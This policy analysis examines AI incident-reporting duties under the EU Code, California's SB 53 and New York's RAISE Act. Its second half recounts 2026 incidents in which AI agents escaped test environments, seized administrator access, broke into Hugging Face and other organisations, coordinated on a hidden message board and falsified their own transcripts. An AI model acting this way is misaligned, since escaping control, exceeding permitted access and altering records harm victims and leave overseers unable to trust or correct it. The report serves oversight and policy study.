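A published framework is a poor guide to whether a company has accepted the Code's duties on incidents. Meta published a framework without signing the Code, while Mistral signed the Code but was missing from METR's list of published frameworks.

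### Templates from METR and the Commission

Companies without an incident process could borrow some of the text for one from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. METR updated it to match the final Code on 13 August 2025, eleven days after the duty began. Its section on serious incidents restates Commitment 9 almost point by point, including the outside sources to watch, the nine items of information, the deadlines and the five-year retention period.

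Under the template, serious incident reports can prompt more intensive testing of a model. A serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model, can require an updated model report. The template also suggests who should lead the response, such as the head of research or the head of product, and includes serious incident report forms among its monitoring methods.

A company could quickly adopt this template and still be unable to handle an incident, because it contains no severity scale, on-call rota or instructions for the person who receives the first report. METR also warned that the template might not fully comply with the Code. It is most useful as a checklist of what a compliant company has to promise.

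The Commission's form of 4 November 2025 helps companies report serious incidents. The Commission said it would make reporting more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Digital Policy Alert explained that providers can use the form to show that they comply with Article 55. The form lists the information the AI Office wants, but companies still have to identify the victim, the model version and the inputs. The law firm act legal expected the reporting duty to require "significant effort, new processes, and cultural change" within companies.

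### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, group its critical safety incidents into four types:

- death or injury because a developer has lost control of a model;
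- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under the California Legislature's bill, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers can amend a report when they learn more. Members of the public can also report these incidents to the same office, so the state may hear about an incident before the developer reports it.

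New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days under California's SB 53, and requires more detailed frameworks. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise very similar.

The American laws share terms with the Code but overlap with it less than those terms suggest. The next table applies the EU and Californian rules to five hypothetical events.

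| Event | First report under the Code | First report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after a model miscalculates a drug dose | 10 days | Probably none |
| An attack using a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts a local power grid, and nobody is hurt | 2 days | None, unless the damage is catastrophic |
| A thief copies model weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | None |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, and nobody is hurt | Not clearly covered | 15 days |
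| A model escapes its developer's control, injures someone and could soon kill others | 15 days for serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU rules cover many more ordinary harms than California's. California's rules cover a kind of dangerous behaviour even if it hurts nobody, and they require faster reporting in an emergency than the Code does. A developer that operates in both places needs a process that covers the EU's wider range of harms and meets California's emergency deadline.

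### Which changes the EU can take credit for

SB 53 probably explains why companies began to describe their incident processes in public. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other topics, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Under the Code, companies must give the AI Office a full framework but publish only a summary, and only where necessary. Anthropic published its compliance framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect and four and a half months after the EU duty did. OpenAI also uses the Californian term "critical safety incident" in the heading of its incident section.

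The contents are harder to attribute. OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, figures that come from California's definition of catastrophic risk. But the rule about updating a Model Report after a serious incident applies to models under the AI Act, and the Irish board's role exists for EU purposes, so both are mostly due to the EU.

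OpenAI was already describing and publishing root cause analyses in the spring of 2025, before the EU or California reporting duties existed. Root cause analysis also appears in its 2026 framework. Kodama and Chen list it among the contents of an EU report and don't mention it for California, which might suggest that OpenAI included it because of the Code. Given the earlier analyses, the Code may have extended the practice to more kinds of incident without having introduced it.

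Companies also influenced lawmakers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the American proposals that became law were the more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law's requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Those requirements included reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. There is no public evidence that any developer routinely reported such incidents to a government in 2025, so Anthropic's statement overstated industry practice on this point.

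The clearest test of the Code's effect would be a developer covered by the EU rules but not by California's SB 53, because any incident process it built could hardly be a response to the California law. Companies whose largest models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are in that position, but none has published enough about incidents for the test to work.

The Code's effect should be easiest to identify in the duties that only the EU imposes: five-year record retention, near-miss patterns, updates every four weeks, reports on ordinary deaths and injuries, and telling downstream companies about reporting channels. But apart from reporting, developers have published almost nothing about how they carry out these duties, so there is little evidence for measuring it.

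### What existed, what developers adapted and what was new

The next table classifies each requirement of Commitment 9. "Had it" means large developers were already doing the work for harm or misuse involving their models. "Adapted" means they had a process for a narrower or different purpose and could extend it. "New" means there is no sign of an equivalent before the Code and some sign of one since. The labels describe large developers as a group and rely heavily on evidence from OpenAI, which published the most on the subject.

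| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence before August 2025 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor released models | Had it | Abuse detection, bounties, misuse reports | OpenAI includes automated monitoring in its plan |
| Watch outside sources | New as a routine | Tips and chance discoveries | OpenAI names the press, regulators and off-platform activity |
| Give users a reporting channel | Had it | Forms and email addresses | OpenAI counts support tickets and forms as warnings |
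| Tell downstream companies about channels | Cannot be told | Microsoft accepted customers' reports | No published procedure |
| Dates, chain of events, company's response | Had it | Accounts of the GPT-4o and Grok failures | OpenAI investigates scope and cause |
| Harm and victims | Adapted | Victims counted after a data leak, but not after model failures | OpenAI investigates "impact" |
| Model version and material on its role | Cannot be told | Misuse reports that left out the version | No published procedure |
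| Recommendations to authorities | Cannot be told | No public example | No published procedure |
| Root cause analysis | Adapted | Reviews of significant incidents at OpenAI | A standard part of OpenAI's plan |
| Patterns such as near misses | Cannot be told | Google reviewed attempted misuse | Missing from OpenAI's framework |
| First report by a deadline | New for harm caused by a model | 72-hour notices of data breaches | OpenAI checks incidents for reporting duties |
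| Four-weekly updates and a final report | Cannot be told | Data breach notices sent in stages | No published procedure |
| Keep records for five years | Cannot be told | Audit records with no stated period | No period in OpenAI's framework |

Developers mostly had the parts that help them protect their own products. They want to detect abuse, fix model misbehavior and understand its causes, whether or not a regulator asks. The requirements marked "new" or "cannot be told" mostly serve victims, customers' customers or officials.

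### Where new work was most likely

A misuse team usually starts with a suspicious account and investigates what its owner is doing. Someone monitoring court filings or local news starts instead with an injured person and has to find out whether the company's model was involved. The Code has companies search such sources themselves. OpenAI's phrase "notification from regulators or the press" only partly covers this, because it could mean waiting for a journalist to call. OpenAI's reviews of off-platform activity may include such searches, but the company doesn't describe those reviews.

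Linking harm to a particular version of a model may be the hardest technical task. Suppose a hospital uses a software company's product, which sends the hospital's questions to a developer's model. The hospital knows what its staff saw and when, and the software company may know which request produced the answer. Only the developer knows which version of the model replied and which filters were running. To reconstruct the event, all three need records they can match, and the developer must still have its own. A developer that handles only complaints from its own users can avoid much of this work, because it already has the user's account and conversation.

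Companies probably had too much material on near misses and no agreed way to sort it. A company has to decide which blocked requests could have led to a serious incident, record those consistently, and find them months later when a similar attack succeeds. The industry's 2025 objection to near-miss reporting suggests that at least some companies had not finished this work, and nothing published since shows whether they did.

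Telling downstream companies where to report takes much less work. A notice in the technical documentation and a form would cover most of it, and developers may have added both without mentioning them in a framework. Handling a customer's report is harder, because the developer has to decide whether its model was involved in harm that occurred in a product it has never seen.

Developers could reuse their data-breach routines for reports with deadlines, but they needed new rules for when the reporting period begins. One person has to record when the company became aware that its model was involved. Another has to decide which laws apply, possibly within 24 hours, and send different information to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento. The Future of Life Institute criticised the fuller frameworks of 2026 for sometimes not making clear who had the authority to decide, which would quickly cause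 practical problems under a two-day deadline.

Anthropic may also have needed to work on retention. In April 2026, eight months after the EU duty began, the company said it had completed an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The report covered safeguards in general, so Anthropic may already have had a rule to keep incident files for five years.

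### How far publication dates can mislead

Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy on noncompliance reporting in February 2026 and published it on 24 March, so anyone relying on the public version would date the changes about a month late. The error could be years for a process that a company had no reason to publish until SB 53 required it. For example, OpenAI's response plan could have existed in some form in 2024 without making much difference to the public record.

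The verdict "new" is therefore the least certain one in the table, because a company could disprove it by producing an internal procedure dated before August 2025. "Had it" is more certain because it relies on published cases and channels that outsiders could see at the time.

The AI Office is in a better position to answer the question. Under METR's template, which follows the Code, companies send the office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Officials can also ask for the internal procedures behind the framework, which would normally include a version history.

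Published descriptions can also overstate what developers do in practice. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty is some reason to believe that OpenAI's plan exists and that staff use it, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to qualify the public version with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if needed", both of which appear in its two pages on incidents.

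## How the new reporting processes worked in the incidents of 2026

The first public tests of the duty to report serious incidents came in the summer of 2026, about a year after it began. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had broken into other organisations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. These incidents are better evidence of the companies' procedures than their published frameworks, because they show what the companies noticed, whom they told and how long it took. But all of them involved models acting without permission, so they are little evidence of how a developer would handle a patient's death after a model gave a wrong answer, the kind of harm for which developers seemed least prepared before the Code.

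### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed first and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the platform the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

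The victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own activity, much as users had been the first to notice several of the earlier failures. OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of making that connection, whereas the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system had stayed secret for more than a year. This comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because the public already knew about the 2026 break-in.

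OpenAI also had earlier signs that something was wrong. Staff revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described the warnings and how staff responded in its technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date | Warning | Response |
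|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | Staff traced it to a test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July |
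| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI's systems and staff found the problem repeatedly, and the failure was mostly in escalating it. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about it eight days later. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident, and that it should have responded sooner to some of those signs.

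OpenAI also said its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after improving its monitoring with hindsight.

The fixes concern details that the public summary of OpenAI's incident response plan had left out. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing severity-based triggers for escalating misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer didn't intend. It also said it would specify which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The unpublished plan evidently lacked some of these details too, at least for this kind of incident.

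The new processes include one firm time limit. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before the Code, none of the developers' published frameworks had a rule this specific for harmful behaviour by a model. The rule covers containment and sets no deadline for considering whether to notify a regulator.

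### What OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. No company is known to have told an authority about harm its model had caused in any of the seven earlier cases. OpenAI made its report under a duty that had not yet begun when its chatbot flattered users in April 2025.

It is harder to judge whether the report was on time, because Euractiv gives neither its date nor its contents. If the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied and OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July. But OpenAI already knew on 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its own internal services. If that was a serious breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could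 argue that the July outage looked like a contained problem in a research environment. The Code does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's awareness, an ambiguity that could have moved the deadline by more than two weeks in this case.

OpenAI's public report shows that the company could supply much of the information the Code calls for. OpenAI named the models, described what the agents had copied from Hugging Face, explained why safeguards had failed, and gave a timeline with most events listed to the minute. In contrast, its 2025 account of the "Wrong Number" scam gave no start or end dates and no model version. The evidence was easier to gather in 2026 because OpenAI was running the models itself and had strong reasons to investigate.

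OpenAI's disclosure in the United States was voluntary, and Platformer pointed out that no rule obliged the company to publish so much detail. California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The break-in therefore led to a report in Brussels but no mandatory report in California, even though OpenAI now covers the EU's and California's rules in a single framework.

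### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, work on its premises for six days to examine the agents' behaviour. The three researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models.

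OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. The outside investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their scope excluded the company's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. They therefore didn't examine why the warnings in May and June had failed to stop the tests, which is the most important question for incident handling.

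The investigators had more success testing the quality of the records. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated from it that their material captured a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and an unknown share ended too early. Individual actions had no timestamps. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

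Agents had also deliberately falsified small entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found no successful deletions of messages but couldn't rule them out, partly because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran it. A company could therefore follow the Code's five-year retention rule perfectly and still keep an altered record. None of the retention practices that developers described before the Code addressed this problem, and the Code's drafters were presumably thinking more about companies failing to keep records than about models altering them.

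Staff needed both companies' records to link the break-in to OpenAI, which they did by finding the same stolen credentials in both investigations. The models involved could be identified only from OpenAI's side. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not exclude a small contribution from other models.

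The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They acknowledged that the model had made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A regulator with a small staff would face the same problem if a company sent it the underlying records.

### RubyGems and other incidents without a formal report

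On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI also had not filed one about the German-language website that its agents had turned into a discussion forum. Euractiv took this as a sign that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

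That seems right, though a narrow interpretation may still be correct. If the agents only fetched public files, there was no serious incident. If they tried to break in and failed, it was probably a near miss, which signatories don't have to report separately. The stronger criticism concerns the Hugging Face report, because the Code asks for patterns plausibly connected to a serious incident, and unauthorised activity by the same company's agents two months earlier could well be one. The spokesperson's statement doesn't establish whether OpenAI mentioned RubyGems in that report, or whether it knew about the activity before the researchers published their findings.

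OpenAI was also slow to report an incident outside the EU. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CEPA, the company discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

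The Code's staged reports are meant to prevent this kind of delay by letting developers submit the first report before they know the root cause. OpenAI had been able to report early with incomplete information since at least March 2023, when it notified the Irish data protection authority within three days of the ChatGPT leak. It evidently did not yet do the same for every government its agents might affect. The choice of a public inbox also recalls the 2023 dispute with Italy over whom OpenAI should have notified.

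In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. Both came more than a year after the EU duty began and days after outsiders revealed the RubyGems activity.

### Anthropic's and Google's incidents

One of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, in an incident that became public in July. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. Her account doesn't establish whether Anthropic also filed a serious incident report, or who first noticed the access.

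Anthropic published its own investigation, which Fischer and Presta called comprehensive. It had also been open about earlier failures, disclosing breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but those breaches were easier to disclose because they had harmed nobody outside the company.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited almost two months to tell the public and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the AI Office sooner in a confidential report. The case shows why a developer needs to hear quickly from anyone who tests its models, since the first evidence of an incident may be on someone else's computers.

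METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR asked developers to log such behaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, including the "motives" behind the models' actions. This request suggests systematic logging was still not standard practice a year after the Code.

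### Whether a break-in during testing is a serious incident

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required the report. Fischer and Presta consider the matter unclear. They cite the Lawfare article for the argument that the Act's definition would not cover the break-in, although Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable.

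One of the two disputes is about the harm. The break-in caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and did not obviously infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property, so it does not fit well into any category in Article 3(49). The Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding.

The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, and OpenAI signed it. A signatory would find it awkward to argue that these breaches never needed reporting. A company that hadn't signed could more easily argue that only the four harms in the Act need to be reported. The guidance refers to breaches that affect a model or its physical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, which may fit the guidance better than the damage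 to Hugging Face does.

The other dispute is whether the Act covers the tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin say this excludes the tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

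This is the stronger objection, but I don't think it settles the matter. The Act's preamble includes incidents that arise from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt, although a preamble can't override an article. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, and if it was already on the market at the time, the exemption for unreleased models would not obviously protect OpenAI. The internal research model is a harder case because OpenAI never meant to release it.

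Under these arguments, the duty to report would be weakest when an incident involved only an unreleased model and caused at most limited damage to someone else's systems. Many of the most capable models that developers run are unreleased. Unless the Commission or a court clarifies the law, a company could learn of a serious failure in its research and have a credible legal argument for not reporting it.

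### What the AI Office asked

The Commission first reacted publicly on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began. Senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the reporting duty. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said the requests dealt with outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. It isn't clear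 whether these first requests covered incident logs, deadlines or retention.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. After the Code, the hardest gap to assess was how these downstream companies would know where to report harm. The new channel helps because they can now go to the regulator even if the developer has told them nothing.

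In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient, and had sent them requests for information. Constantin doesn't specify whether these were the August requests or later ones. The AI Office's finding was about those documents, so it doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's original incident report was inadequate.

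By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office's question about numbers suggests that the reporting duty had not given it a reliable count. The companies may have left out events they should have reported, or correctly left out events below the threshold. Either way, the AI Office had to ask for information that companies with systematic incident records should be able to provide easily. As of early December, no Commission decision, fine or further formal incident report about these cases was publicly known.

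### GovAI's recommendations and the older weaknesses

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for improving incident reporting in the EU and in American states. The last two columns below compare each one with the evidence from before August 2025.

| Recommendation | Weakness before the Code? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Yes | No developer described a routine for reporting them to an authority |
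| Cover training, testing and internal use | Partly | Some developers logged internal use, but most described incidents involving released products |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Yes | Companies investigated their own failures |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to particular agents | Partly | Misuse reports left out model versions, but autonomous agents made the problem much harder |
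| Specify which data developers must preserve | Yes | No developer published a retention period for records of model incidents |
| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | Yes | Fear of liability gave companies a reason to stay silent |
| Require plans for fixing failures, check them and share the lessons | Yes | Companies chose their own fixes, and sharing between developers was voluntary |

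The recommendation on near misses responds to the drafters' decision to drop separate reporting. The events of May and June 2026 are a good argument for GovAI's position, because a report about them could have led someone outside OpenAI to ask why the tests were still running. But a rule that covered every attempt to get around a control would probably send the AI Office more reports than it could handle. The rule would need a threshold based on how close a model came to causing harm, which is much harder to define than a death or a stolen file.

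It is easier to write a rule for preserving logs. The Code sets a retention period but doesn't list the logs that signatories must create. A requirement to record the time of each action, and to store a copy of the log where the model can't alter it, would have helped Wijk and colleagues with two of their main difficulties.

Their account also supports mandatory investigations. They knew that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said this influenced some of their judgement calls when writing and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

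Legal protection for candid reports would help most when a company knows an event is serious but fears the consequences of admitting it, as a developer might after a death. It would have helped less in the RubyGems case, where OpenAI said it could not confirm that anything harmful had happened.
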